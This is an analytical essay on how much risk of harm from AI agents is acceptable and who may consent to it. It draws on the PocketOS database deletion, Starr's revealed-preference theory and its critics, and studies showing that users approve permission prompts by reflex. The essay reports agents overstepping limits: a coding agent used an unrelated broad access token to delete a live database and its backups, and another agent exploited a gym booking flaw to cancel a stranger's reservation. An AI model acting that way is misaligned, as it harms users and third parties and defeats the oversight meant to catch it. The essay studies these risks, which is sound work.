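# How much risk of harm is acceptable from AI agents that act for their users, and who may consent to it

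## What has to be decided when someone sets a limit on the harm an agent may do?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act for a person or firm, for example by sending email, running code, changing files or paying a bill. Agents sometimes make mistakes that lose people money, records or a day's work. No known safeguard brings the chance of a mistake to zero, so whoever uses an agent accepts some chance of harm, usually without working out how much. How large may that chance be before someone should stop the agent, restrict it or make it ask first? And when the harm would fall on a person who never chose to use the agent, whose agreement counts? Engineers, psychologists and philosophers have argued over much the same questions since the late 1960s, mostly about reactors, chemicals and cars.

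### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, the date given in the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry, a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The next day the founder, Crane, posted a long account on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. Crane wrote that the agent was Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6.

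Cursor was doing a routine job in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes away from live data. When its login details didn't match, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume. This required an access token, which works as a password between programs, and the agent found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created the token to manage web domains, but it also gave authority over everything else PocketOS kept at Railway, the company that hosted its data, including the power to delete it. In nine seconds, one command deleted the volume, along with the live database and the backups that Railway stored in the same place.

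The next morning, a Saturday, renters arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails, because the only backup available was three months old. He wrote his post before anyone knew whether the data would be recovered, and described three months of reservations as gone. But *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026) reports that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of its chief executive and Crane getting in touch. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* gives two days for the whole recovery.

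Four parties matter in a case like this. The user is the person or firm the agent acts for. The deployer is the organisation that sets the agent's permissions and decides where it may operate. The provider is the company that builds the agent or the model inside it. A third party is anyone else the agent's actions can harm. PocketOS was both user and deployer, which is normal for a small firm; in a larger one, an employee might use an agent whose permissions the IT department had set. Cursor's maker and Anthropic were the providers. The rental firms and the renters at their counters were third parties. Crane described them as "people who had no idea any of it was possible". Railway fits none of these roles well. It neither built the agent nor used it, but its design choices determined whether one command could wipe out a customer's records.

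All of these companies affected how large the risk was, but they disagree about how much each contributed. Crane faults Cursor, whose built-in instructions told the agent not to run destructive commands unasked, and faults Railway more. Computing reports that many readers of his post blamed PocketOS for letting an agent near critical work. Crane also complains that Railway offered no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists several narrower kinds but concedes that customers could not easily tell which to pick. The same agent, with the same error rate, is much less dangerous with a narrow token than with a broad one, so a limit has to cover the agent together with its permissions and the systems it can reach. A provider that tests only the model cannot know whether a given deployment meets the limit.

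An agent can also harm people other than its user. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* describes a case in which the user bore the loss, including a year of lecture notes. But the user benefited in the case reported in OECD's *Claude AI Agent Hacks Melbourne Gym Booking System, Cancels User's Reservation* (2026), where an agent exploited a security flaw in a gym's booking system and cancelled a stranger's reservation to move its user up the waitlist. The OECD's summary is short and machine-written, so its details may be unreliable. Still, a user who weighed only their own gains and losses would have had no reason to forbid that action.

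### Acceptable compared with what?

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a paper from the years of argument over nuclear power, define a risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and how bad would it be? In symbols, a risk is a set of triplets,

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N,

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ the damage it would do. Take an assistant that handles a small firm's email, files and invoices. Its list might start with a payment reminder to the wrong customer, which is likely and cheap, and run through an invoice paid twice to the loss of the firm's client files, which is unlikely and could ruin it.

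Kaplan and Garrick think it is misleading to reduce risk to probability times damage, as people often do. A 1-in-10 chance of losing $100 and a 1-in-10,000 chance of losing $100,000 both come to an expected loss of $10, but a firm with $50,000 in the bank could easily cover the first loss and would not survive the second. Kaplan and Garrick would keep the whole curve, which gives, for each level of damage, the probability of at least that much. One number therefore cannot serve as the limit for everything the assistant might do, and harms as different as a stray reminder and a lost client archive need separate limits.

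Kaplan and Garrick also hold that risk depends on what the observer knows. In their example, a man in Los Angeles who didn't know there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox would have said that reaching in was safe. Crane similarly thought the token managed only domain names, so his list of scenarios didn't include the deletion of his database. To cover such gaps, Kaplan and Garrick add an entry called "other" to the list for scenarios nobody has thought of, and estimate its probability from the experience available. There is little such experience with agents, so any figure for "other" is a rough guess.

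A risk can be acceptable without being harmless. Kaplan and Garrick wrote that people are "not able in life to avoid risk but only to choose between risks". When critics attacked a large reactor safety study because no list of accidents could be complete, Kaplan and Garrick replied that any alternative to building reactors would also need a risk analysis, with the same gap. On this view, a risk is acceptable when the benefits justify it and no available alternative gives much the same benefit with less danger.

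For the small firm, the alternatives include an employee who does the invoices by hand and also makes mistakes. They also include other versions of the assistant. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that an agent's autonomy is a design decision, separate from its capability. They sort autonomy into five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The same model could draft emails for the owner to send, or send them itself while the owner watches.

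In an account of its work on trustworthy agents, Anthropic reports productivity gains from autonomous agents among its customers and its own staff, but acknowledges that less oversight leaves more room for an agent to misread what its user wants. Leib reports that, four days after the deletion, Crane told ABC News he was still "extremely bullish on AI" and would keep using it every day, though he also said he had thought his company was protected. If he weighed only the benefits of agents to PocketOS against the harm this one did to it, he might well accept the risk again.

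Comparing the agent with alternatives gives a different result. Railway's dashboard already delayed each deletion by 48 hours so that customers could undo it, but the agent used Railway's programming interface, where deletions took effect immediately. Abdelwahab writes that Railway added the same 48-hour delay to the interface within days of the incident. An agent can do nearly all the same work with that delay in place, so the risk of running without it was hard to justify, however valuable the agent was to PocketOS.

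### What agents do in practice

Some of the best evidence on how often agents take irreversible actions comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). The paper sampled 998,481 tool calls (single uses of a tool) from customer traffic on Anthropic's public API and used Claude to classify them. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible; the paper's example is sending an email to a customer. Agents that appeared to have at least one kind of safeguard made 80% of the calls. These safeguards included restricted permissions and a requirement for human approval, though approval protects only as far as the human reads the request. A human appeared to have some involvement in 73% of the calls.

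These figures are less certain than they appear. When the researchers checked Claude's work by hand, it had sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so they treat their estimates of involvement as upper bounds. But customers may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. Many of the riskiest-looking calls were probably security tests rather than real work. The sample counts individual calls, so an agent that edits a file 200 times has 200 times the weight of one that sends a single email, and nearly half the calls came from software engineering. The data cover only one provider's customers between late 2025 and early 2026.

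Human involvement falls as tasks become more complex, which the averages don't show and which matters for setting limits. Humans had some involvement in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex. Part of Anthropic's explanation is that the more steps a task has, the less feasible it is for a person to approve each one.

Irreversibility is also hard to judge from a single call. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer lost a volume through the same delete command. In the support thread, *Postgress volume lost*, a Railway employee said that such deletions were immediate and permanent, yet Railway later recovered PocketOS's data. Nor does irreversibility show how serious an action is. An email with a typing error can't be unsent but hurts no one, while a deletion can do harm even if the data is recovered. *An AI agent deleted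 a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) puts the PocketOS outage at more than 30 hours, and it disrupted its customers' Saturday. The 0.8% is a rough measure of how many actions can't be undone, which is different from how many are dangerous.

### From one action to a year, and to a million firms

Suppose the small firm's assistant takes 50,000 actions a year, about 200 each working day. Borrow Anthropic's 0.8% as an illustration, and 400 of those actions are irreversible. Suppose also that each of the 400 goes wrong with probability 1 in 1,000. That figure is an assumption for the sake of the arithmetic, not a measurement. If the errors are independent, the chance that a year passes without one is 0.999 multiplied by itself 400 times, or about 67%. The chance of at least one error is

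1 − 0.999⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 33%.

An assistant that takes 400 irreversible actions a year for a firm, and gets 999 out of every 1,000 right, has about a one-in-three chance each year of making at least one mistake that can't be undone. If a million firms use the same assistant, it takes 400 million irreversible actions a year and makes about 400,000 errors. Roughly 330,000 firms have at least one error, and about 60,000 of those have two or more.

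Someone who proposes a limit of "1 in 1,000" has not proposed anything until they add what the thousand is a thousand of. A limit can apply to each action, to each user's year or to the whole population of users, and the three pull far apart:

| Chance of error per irreversible action | Chance of at least one error per firm per year | Expected errors per year across a million firms |
|---|---|---|
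| 1 in 1,000 | 33% | 400,000 |
| 1 in 40,000 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1 in 400 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

A limit of 1% per firm per year may seem strict to the firm's owner, and it requires an assistant 40 times as reliable as the one in the first row, but it still allows 10,000 errors a year across the population. To allow no more than one error a year in the whole population, a regulator would have to set the rate per action so low that no test of practical size could confirm it.

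The results depend a good deal on the inputs. An assistant that mostly handles email will probably take more irreversible actions than the average agent in Anthropic's sample. If the share is 5% instead of 0.8%, the firm's chance of at least one error in a year rises from 33% to 92%. The number of actions matters just as much, and it is rising. In a later study of about 400,000 coding sessions, Anthropic found that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, and that users of its own coding agent spent an average of 20 hours a week with it. If the limit per action stays the same while the number of actions doubles, the expected number of errors also doubles.

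The assumption that errors are independent is also weak. Suppose errors come in batches of ten, as they would if the assistant put the wrong bank details on ten invoices in a row. The total across a million firms is still 400,000, but only about 4% of firms now have any errors, and each of those has at least ten. Errors can also affect many firms at once, because a million assistants built on one model share its faults. There might then be few errors one year and hundreds of thousands within days the next. Under a limit on the average, this pattern would count as just as safe as a steady rate of errors.

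Whoever sets the limit must also decide what counts as one action. The PocketOS deletion was a single command, so a tally of errors would count it once, although it affected rental firms across the country. In September, *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that a coding agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds, which could count as one error or 48,000 depending on how the agent issued its commands.

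None of the three limits caps the total risk to a person affected by many firms' agents. Suppose each firm's 400 irreversible actions a year affect 200 customers, two actions each. A customer of one such firm has a 0.2% chance of suffering an error in a year, but for someone who deals with 30 of them, and so is affected by 60 actions, the chance is about 6%. Even if all 30 firms kept within their yearly limits, that customer's risk would rise each time another firm they bought from started using an assistant. No single user or deployer can see the total risk, and the customer hasn't agreed to any of it.

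## Can past behaviour show how much risk people accept?

People already live with many risks that they could have refused, banned or paid to reduce. If their choices follow a pattern, someone setting a limit for agents might base it on that pattern instead of inventing a number. A preference inferred from what people do, rather than from what they say, is called a revealed preference. The best-known attempt to find society's revealed preferences about risk is Chauncey Starr's *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969). Starr, then dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted criteria for national decisions about large technologies, and he used nuclear power as his test case.

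### Starr's argument

Starr assumed that national accident records are good enough to show consistent patterns in the deaths that technology causes, and that the preferences behind those patterns last long enough to predict what people will accept in future. Both assumptions rest on a view of how the patterns arise. According to *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, Starr supposed that society had reached an "essentially optimum" balance of risk and benefit by trial and error. On this view, if cars killed too many people for the good they did, people would drive less or legislators would step in, and society would accept the death rate that remained.

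Starr measured risk in deaths per hour of exposure, so that he could compare an hour on a ski slope with an hour in a car. He measured benefit in dollars per person per year. For an activity people choose, such as skiing, he used the amount the average participant spent on it. For one they can hardly avoid, such as using electricity, he used the amount it added to a person's income. Electricity took about 35% of the energy used in the United States, and national output rises and falls with energy use. From this he estimated the benefit of electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, almost a quarter of output per person.

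He then plotted risk against benefit and drew three results from his charts:

- The public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones that bring the same benefit.
- Acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit. If R is the risk and B the benefit, R is proportional to B³, so people will accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. Starr found the same pattern in mining, where accident rates rose with roughly the cube of the hourly wage.
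- The death rate from disease seems to serve as a psychological yardstick for other risks. About one American in a hundred died of disease each year, or roughly one death per million hours of life. As driving became safer, more people drove, and by the time nearly everyone did, the risk had levelled off close to that rate.

The method has an advantage over asking people. Someone who tells an interviewer that every risk is too high loses nothing by saying so, while a miner who leaves a dangerous pit gives up a wage. Even a critic, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, accepted part of the argument. In *Note on Starr's analysis*, a private and undated page, he considered cases where an activity's danger rises and falls but people keep spending the same amount on it. He thought Starr was probably right that the risk in such cases can't matter far more to them than the money does.

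If the three results held, a regulator could set limits on agents by estimating what an agent is worth to its users, looking up the matching risk, and dividing it by 1,000 for third parties, who never chose the agent. But Starr counted deaths, while agents mostly cause losses of money, records and time, for which no comparable national accident statistics exist. A re-examination of Starr's own data also failed to support his numbers.

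### The same data, fitted again

In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) kept Starr's methods but used a computer to find the curves that best fitted the points from his charts. For voluntary activities, risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8, rather than Starr's 3. Doubling the benefit therefore went with about 3.5 times the risk instead of eight times.

The involuntary curve had weaker support, with only four points: motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards. Starr had assigned no benefit to natural hazards, so their position along the benefit axis was arbitrary. When Otway and Cohen dropped that point and fitted the other three, risk rose with about the sixth power of benefit, so doubling the benefit multiplied the risk by about 64. It's also odd that this curve includes cars and airliners. Many people in 1969 had no practical way to get to work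 except by car, but plenty of driving was for pleasure. Moving even one of these points to the other curve would change both curves.

The factor of 1,000 depended on the two curves having the same exponent. On Starr's logarithmic scales, where each equal step multiplies the value by the same amount, a relationship R = kBⁿ appears as a straight line with slope n. Two lines with the same slope stay the same distance apart, and Starr read that distance as a factor of 1,000. With Otway and Cohen's exponents, the ratio of voluntary to involuntary risk becomes

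Rᵥ / Rᵢ = (kᵥ / kᵢ) × B^1.8 / B^6 = (kᵥ / kᵢ) / B^4.2,

which shrinks about 18-fold each time the benefit doubles. Suppose, for illustration, that the ratio is 1,000 for activities worth $200 a year. By $400 it has fallen to about 54, and a little above $1,000 the lines cross. Past that point, people would seem to accept more risk from things imposed on them than from things they choose, which is hard to believe.

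Otway and Cohen didn't believe their exponent of 6 either. They wrote that so few points couldn't justify fitted curves of any kind, and that they had used the curves only as an impartial test of Starr's. The involuntary fit used three points, just one more than it takes to fix a straight line, so their exponent deserves no more trust than Starr's 3. They still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid a risk matter a good deal to whether people accept it.

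The mining result depended on how much of the wage counts as pay for danger. Starr used the whole wage, but a miner would earn something even if the mine were perfectly safe. Otway and Cohen put this basic wage at about $2.00 an hour in 1967, subtracted it, and found that risk rose roughly in a straight line with the remainder. For example, if pay rises by a third, from $3 to $4 an hour, Starr's cube relationship implies an accident rate about 2.4 times as high. But the part of the wage above $2 doubles, from $1 to $2, so the accident rate would rise roughly in proportion to that part.

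The straight-line relationship is also uncertain. Otway and Cohen cite handbooks on setting wages in which job hazard accounts for at most 10% of pay, yet in their subtraction they treat half of a $4 wage as compensation for danger. They also report that Connolly and Mazur, who added other kinds of mining and more states to Starr's data, found no justification for inferring a third-power relationship "or any relationship". Larger coal mines also generally paid more than small ones although they had fewer accidents, whereas they would be expected to pay less if wages depended mainly on risk.

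Otway and Cohen used another reasonable method to estimate the benefit of electricity, based on the output of the American electricity, gas and sanitary industries, about $25 billion a year. Even if electricity accounted for all of it, the benefit would be only about $100 per person, a tenth of Starr's figure. They didn't claim that either figure was right. Theirs is probably too low, because most households would pay more than their bill to avoid losing power altogether, and Starr's is probably too high, because a country without electricity would burn other fuels. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, this tenfold difference in benefit means a thousandfold difference in acceptable risk, as large as the whole gap Starr reported between voluntary and involuntary risks.

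Measuring risk per hour also affects the comparison, much as it matters for agents whether a limit applies per action or per year. An airliner travels about ten times as far in an hour as a car. If both killed passengers at the same rate per hour, the airliner would be about ten times safer per mile, and the mile is the more sensible unit for someone who has to get from New York to Chicago.

The disease yardstick rested on a chart in which driving spread as its risk fell. Otway and Cohen pointed out that Americans were also getting richer. Participation in car travel grew about sevenfold while disposable income after inflation grew about fourfold, so perhaps more people drove because more could afford cars. They offered this only as a possibility, and noted that Starr had never claimed to show cause and effect. But the yardstick can serve as a limit only if the level of risk affected how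 many people drove. If people would have bought cars at twice the death rate, the level at which the rate settled is weak evidence of what they were willing to accept.

### From tolerated to acceptable

Better data would have fixed some of these problems, but it would not have shown that a death rate people put up with is acceptable.

Otway and Cohen point out that accident records measure the actual level of a risk, while people act on the level they believe it to be. People who later get better or worse information may decide differently even if nothing else has changed. Crane didn't know how much authority his token carried. An observer who did know might have concluded that he accepted the danger to his database, but he was acting on a mistaken belief about the risk, so his behaviour doesn't show how much risk he would knowingly take.

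People can also choose only from what is on offer. A driver who bought a car in 1960 may have been willing to pay another $50 for a safer steering column, but if no manufacturer sold one, the purchase couldn't show it. Railway's customers couldn't show a preference for delayed deletions before its programming interface offered them. Safety can stay low because producers never tried anything better, and the records will look the same as if customers had turned down a safer product.

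Bargaining power also affects the records. Miners at small pits earned less and had more accidents than miners at large ones, but it is unlikely that they cared less about their lives. They may have lived too far from a large mine to work there, or had no savings to live on while they looked for another job. An employer who knows this can offer dangerous work with little or no extra pay. An analyst who sees a worker accept a large risk for a small sum then mistakes what is mostly a lack of money for a willingness to take risks.

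Lederberg points out a further flaw in Starr's measure of voluntary benefit. An activity's worth to someone equals the money they spend on it plus the value they put on the risk they run. Starr seemed to tie the risk part to the money part, and Lederberg saw no logical basis for doing so in general. Someone who climbs cliffs without a rope spends almost nothing and risks a great deal, so judged by spending alone, the climb would seem worth hardly anything. The danger may even be part of the attraction, and Lederberg lists "thrill values" among the problems. He also asks what should count as a single activity, such as whether an analyst should lump all knives together or sort them by length and sharpness. "Using an AI agent" is at least as loose a category, since it covers both drafting an email and deleting a database.

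For involuntary risks, it is doubtful that the records show people's preferences. Utilities and officials chose the emissions of power stations, so the records can show at most that the people living downwind failed to stop them. The benefit is also an average over everyone involved, but a person who dies may have gained less than the average, or nothing. The renters affected by the PocketOS deletion also faced an involuntary risk. They kept renting from their car rental firms only because they didn't know that the firms' software supplier used an agent.

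An early dispute shows how a past death rate can become a standard. In a newspaper column of January 1970, Lederberg discussed Starr's comparison of nuclear plants with conventional electric power. Starr had counted all deaths connected in any way with conventional power, which came to four a year for each million-kilowatt station. If a nuclear catastrophe caused ten fatal cancers, a plant could have a catastrophe every two and a half years and still match that rate. Starr argued that investors would demand much more safety than this because they needed a plant to last at least 30 years, so protecting capital might require a safer design than public acceptance did. Lederberg objected that nobody knew whether the fallout would cause five cancers or 500, and that the analysis left out fetal injury and genetic mutation. The same rule would allow a catastrophe every 15 months if each caused five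 cancers, but only one every 125 years if each caused 500.

He also thought the two risks belonged to different markets. At home he could pay for safer wiring, look after his appliances and teach his family to be careful, and what he spent on the last bit of safety showed how much he valued it. He couldn't buy such protection against a reactor, and wrote that he wasn't sure where he could emigrate to escape the risk. People could have paid to make many of the four deaths a year from ordinary electricity less likely, so those deaths couldn't show how many they would accept from a source they could do nothing about.

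Slovic and colleagues report that in surveys done in response to Starr, people tended to judge the current risks of most activities too high. This also casts doubt on the idea of an optimum balance between risks and benefits.

Starr was more careful than many who cited him. He called his analysis approximate and exploratory, and he treated deaths as only one of the social costs, leaving disabilities and other harms to a fuller study. He said he was describing the values implicit in past decisions, without advocating any. His 1969 paper listed the three results under the heading "Conclusions", but in the text he called them "interesting points". Otway and Cohen, who thanked Starr for comments on their draft, said he had placed proper caveats on his work but others were leaving them out. They worried that the simple mathematics was leading people to treat the results almost as laws of human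 behaviour.

### The value of a statistical life

Economists still infer people's preferences from behaviour, but they compare jobs, a narrower choice than Starr's comparison of skiing with electricity. If two jobs differ only in that one has a slightly higher death rate, employers should have to pay more to fill the more dangerous one, and the extra pay shows what workers want in return for the extra risk. Researchers try to isolate this extra pay by using statistics to control for other influences on wages, such as the worker's characteristics and the industry. This partly answers Otway and Cohen's complaint about the miners.

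The result is usually expressed as the value of a statistical life, a confusing name for a price per unit of risk. The economists Viscusi and Aldy, in a review of such estimates, define the benefit as the value of a lower chance of death to the people affected, which is different from the value of the lives that turn out to have been saved. The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* gives an example based on American wage studies. Workers who faced an extra 1-in-100,000 chance of a fatal accident each year earned about $61 more on average. Dividing the pay by the risk gives

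$61 ÷ (1/100,000) = $6.1 million.

Together, 100,000 such workers would receive $6.1 million a year, and on average one more of them would die. No one in the group has agreed to die for $6.1 million. The figure applies only to small risks, so we can't infer that a worker would take a 1-in-10 chance of death for $610,000.

Regulators use the figure to compare the deaths a rule would prevent with what the rule would cost. At about $60 for each 1-in-100,000 chance of death, removing a risk of that size from drinking water is worth up to $60 per person. According to EPA (2017), the US Environmental Protection Agency used a single central value, adjusted for inflation, in most of its main analyses from 1999 onwards.

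The main criticism is that the calculation works only if workers know the risks and have other jobs to choose from. Suppose the workers in the example thought their extra risk was 1 in 200,000, half what it really was. They were then accepting $61 for the smaller risk, and the value of a statistical life should be $12.2 million. If they took the job because it was the only one in town, the $61 reflects the employer's bargaining power as much as their own view of the danger. Poorer workers will tend to accept less money for the same risk, so a value taken from their wages would make their lives seem less worth protecting. Applying the figure to drinking water is also a problem, because the workers were paid $61 a year for their risk, while people with arsenic in their water receive nothing.

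The same calculation can be made for an agent. Suppose firms will choose an assistant that costs $30 a year less than its rival but carries an extra 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of losing all their client files. They would seem to value avoiding one such loss at no more than $30,000. This inference holds only if both assistants are on sale and the firms know the difference in risk, which hardly any could estimate today. Even then, the $30,000 would cover only the loss to the firm, because the clients whose files the assistant might delete had no part in the choice and got none of the $30.

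## Does pressing "approve" show that users accept an agent's risks?

Before taking an action such as deleting a folder, many agents ask the user to allow or refuse it. This request is called an approval prompt. A provider that looks through millions of answers might conclude that users accept the risk, because they can see what the agent is about to do and can refuse with one click, yet they almost never refuse. The provider might then let the agent take the same actions without asking.

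This applies Starr's reasoning to single actions. In some ways the evidence is better than his, because users can always refuse when prompted, while many people in his accident records had no practical way to refuse the risk. But approving an action shows that a user accepts its risk only if they noticed what the action was and had some idea of what it could do. Several studies from 2026 offer evidence on how often users meet those conditions.

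### What users approve

The largest set of figures comes from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (7 August 2026), a post about the company's coding agent. Users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the agent's plans for upcoming work.

Many users had also arranged to see fewer prompts. They started 25% of interactive sessions with prompts switched off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had a standing rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking, and that share was growing by about one percentage point a week. Most of these rules were very broad. A few allowed any command, and far more allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can delete files or send data anywhere.

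Anthropic suspects that many of its users approve prompts by reflex, and doesn't take their approval as acceptance of the risk. The 97% approval rate can't show whether users read the prompts, because most prompts concern harmless commands, and someone who read every word might also approve 97 in 100. To find out whether people are reading, we need to know whether their answers change when the command is dangerous.

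The rejected plans show that users are willing to say no, but people also reject plans for reasons unrelated to risk, such as preferring a different design. Part of the gap probably comes from what users can see. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), prompts for single commands are the most common kind in commercial products and give the least information, often one line of raw code, while plans give much more. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run a Python setup script. The prompt looks routine, but approving it authorises all the code in the script, which the prompt doesn't show. The paper analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files and counts user review as a factor in 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent act without prompts, and in 31, the prompts gave the user too little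 information. Some reports fall into both groups.

Standing rules may be no more deliberate than clicks, even though someone had to set them up. In a small study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they chose "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully. When participants could choose narrower permissions, such as sending email only to addresses at one company, they granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often. Their earlier blanket permissions partly reflected the lack of narrower options.

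### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic also tested whether people's answers to permission prompts depend on the command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. The command did not run, even if the tester approved it.

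Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The company put the same commands to Claude Code's auto mode, in which a separate model checks actions in place of the user, and this check blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The published totals give the full breakdown:

| | Automated check blocked the command | Automated check allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

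Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though the testers who reached 50 prompts may also have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. The automated check blocked the same share of dangerous commands throughout.

A refusal rate of 5% is close to the 3% at which Claude Code's users reject permission prompts of all kinds. Suppose one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and a tired user approves 97% of safe commands and 95% of dangerous ones. About 0.98 of every 1,000 commands this user approves are dangerous, so the approval has removed hardly any of the danger. The approval is also very poor evidence that the user accepted a risk, because they would have approved almost any prompt. The two rates come from different groups of people, so this calculation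 is rough.

Anthropic sells the product that performed better, and the testers weren't working on their own code. A tester who approves a deletion loses nothing, so people with a real database at stake would probably refuse more often than 13.6% of the time. But people who know they are being evaluated may also take more care than usual. Because the test included only dangerous commands, a check that blocked everything would also have scored high. Anthropic's earlier account, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, largely resolves that concern, since the version it describes blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions.

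Anthropic's evidence from real use is harder to interpret. The company examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. In 6.3% of the manually approved sessions, the agent took an action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that scored 7 or higher for harm, a level that includes deleting rows from a live database. The figure for auto mode sessions was 2.4%.

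Those percentages are shares of flagged sessions, which aren't a random sample of all sessions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the company flags 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions but 300 of every 10,000 in auto mode. Serious unrequested harm would then occur in about 6 of the flagged manual sessions and about 7 of the flagged auto mode sessions, so auto mode would have slightly more harm per 10,000 sessions despite its lower percentage. Users also chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. The comparison is consistent with the tester study but supports it less than the percentages suggest.

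### Habit or informed trust?

People who stop reading prompts may have learned from experience that the agent is reliable. Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy gives this some support. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure had passed 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) The company interprets this as active monitoring, in which experienced users let the agent work and step in when they see a reason to, instead of approving every step.

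Some professional developers do describe working like this. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), 17 developers with experience of agents described setting limits before a task, planning it with the agent, watching the work and reviewing the result. They wanted efficient oversight and didn't try to make it perfect. Twelve of them worked at the same large technology company as the researchers, so their habits may not be typical. But someone who runs an agent on a copy of their code and checks the changes afterwards can sensibly skip most approval prompts, because mistakes are easy to undo.

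A survey also found that software practitioners distinguish clearly between actions. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly all were more willing to let an agent read files than to grant other permissions, and 82% were more willing to grant permission in an isolated environment. But 62% said they would never give an agent access to sensitive data, and 56% would never give it full administrative control. These limits are sensible, and someone who kept to them could approve many prompts without being careless.

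The same people were less sure that they read the prompts. Just under half said they read them carefully, a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher. One interviewee said, "There's no way that I can actually go through all the permission requests." Another said that with a delivery due in three hours, they would read nothing, test the result and ship it if it worked. The researchers warn designers of permission systems not to treat repeated approval as a stable preference, because it may come from habit, tiredness or a deadline.

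The rise in interruptions doesn't show that experienced users are watching for danger, either. Users who switch off approval prompts can no longer stop the agent by refusing one and have to interrupt it instead, so interruptions would rise even if users paid no more attention than before. When Anthropic used Claude to classify 500,000 interruptions, it found that users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections (32%). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action was not among the five most common reasons, though some of the corrections may have stopped one.

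People who reach 750 sessions are also a selected group, because those who had a bad accident early on may have given up. Among the company's own staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Those employees may have trusted the agent more because it had become more reliable, but their pattern differs from the customers', and the company can't cite both as signs of closer monitoring.

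### How often people notice a problem

If experience made people's trust better informed, experienced users should be better at noticing when an agent has made a mistake. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested this with 36 people who could program in Python. Each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code passed the supplied checks but contained a hidden defect. In one, for example, the code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

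Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks. In 34 of the 43 they got wrong (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Experience with agents made no measurable difference to how many defects they fixed, but skill in Python did. Beginners fixed 17% and advanced programmers 57%, though those groups had only six and seven people. These results suggest that using agents a lot doesn't teach people to catch an agent's mistakes, though understanding the work it does for them may.

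In 65 of the 71 tasks, participants did more to check the code than run the supplied checks, but often they reran an existing example or asked the agent to review its own work, which wouldn't have exposed the defect. A log of their activity would still have recorded plenty of human involvement.

Their alertness also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the defective task came straight after one in which the checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. If it holds up, users can't be relied on to catch a reliable agent's rare errors, because they see long runs of good results between its mistakes.

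People noticed problems even less often in a larger study. *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) gave 303 people realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents whose work contained a planted problem. With only a general warning at the start, 8.6% noticed anything unusual. A reminder beside every answer raised this to 20%, and an alert that interrupted the work raised it to 25%. People with technical expertise did no better. Before the tasks, about three-quarters of participants had said they often check what AI systems produce. The researchers had hidden the problems deliberately, so people may notice ordinary mistakes more often.

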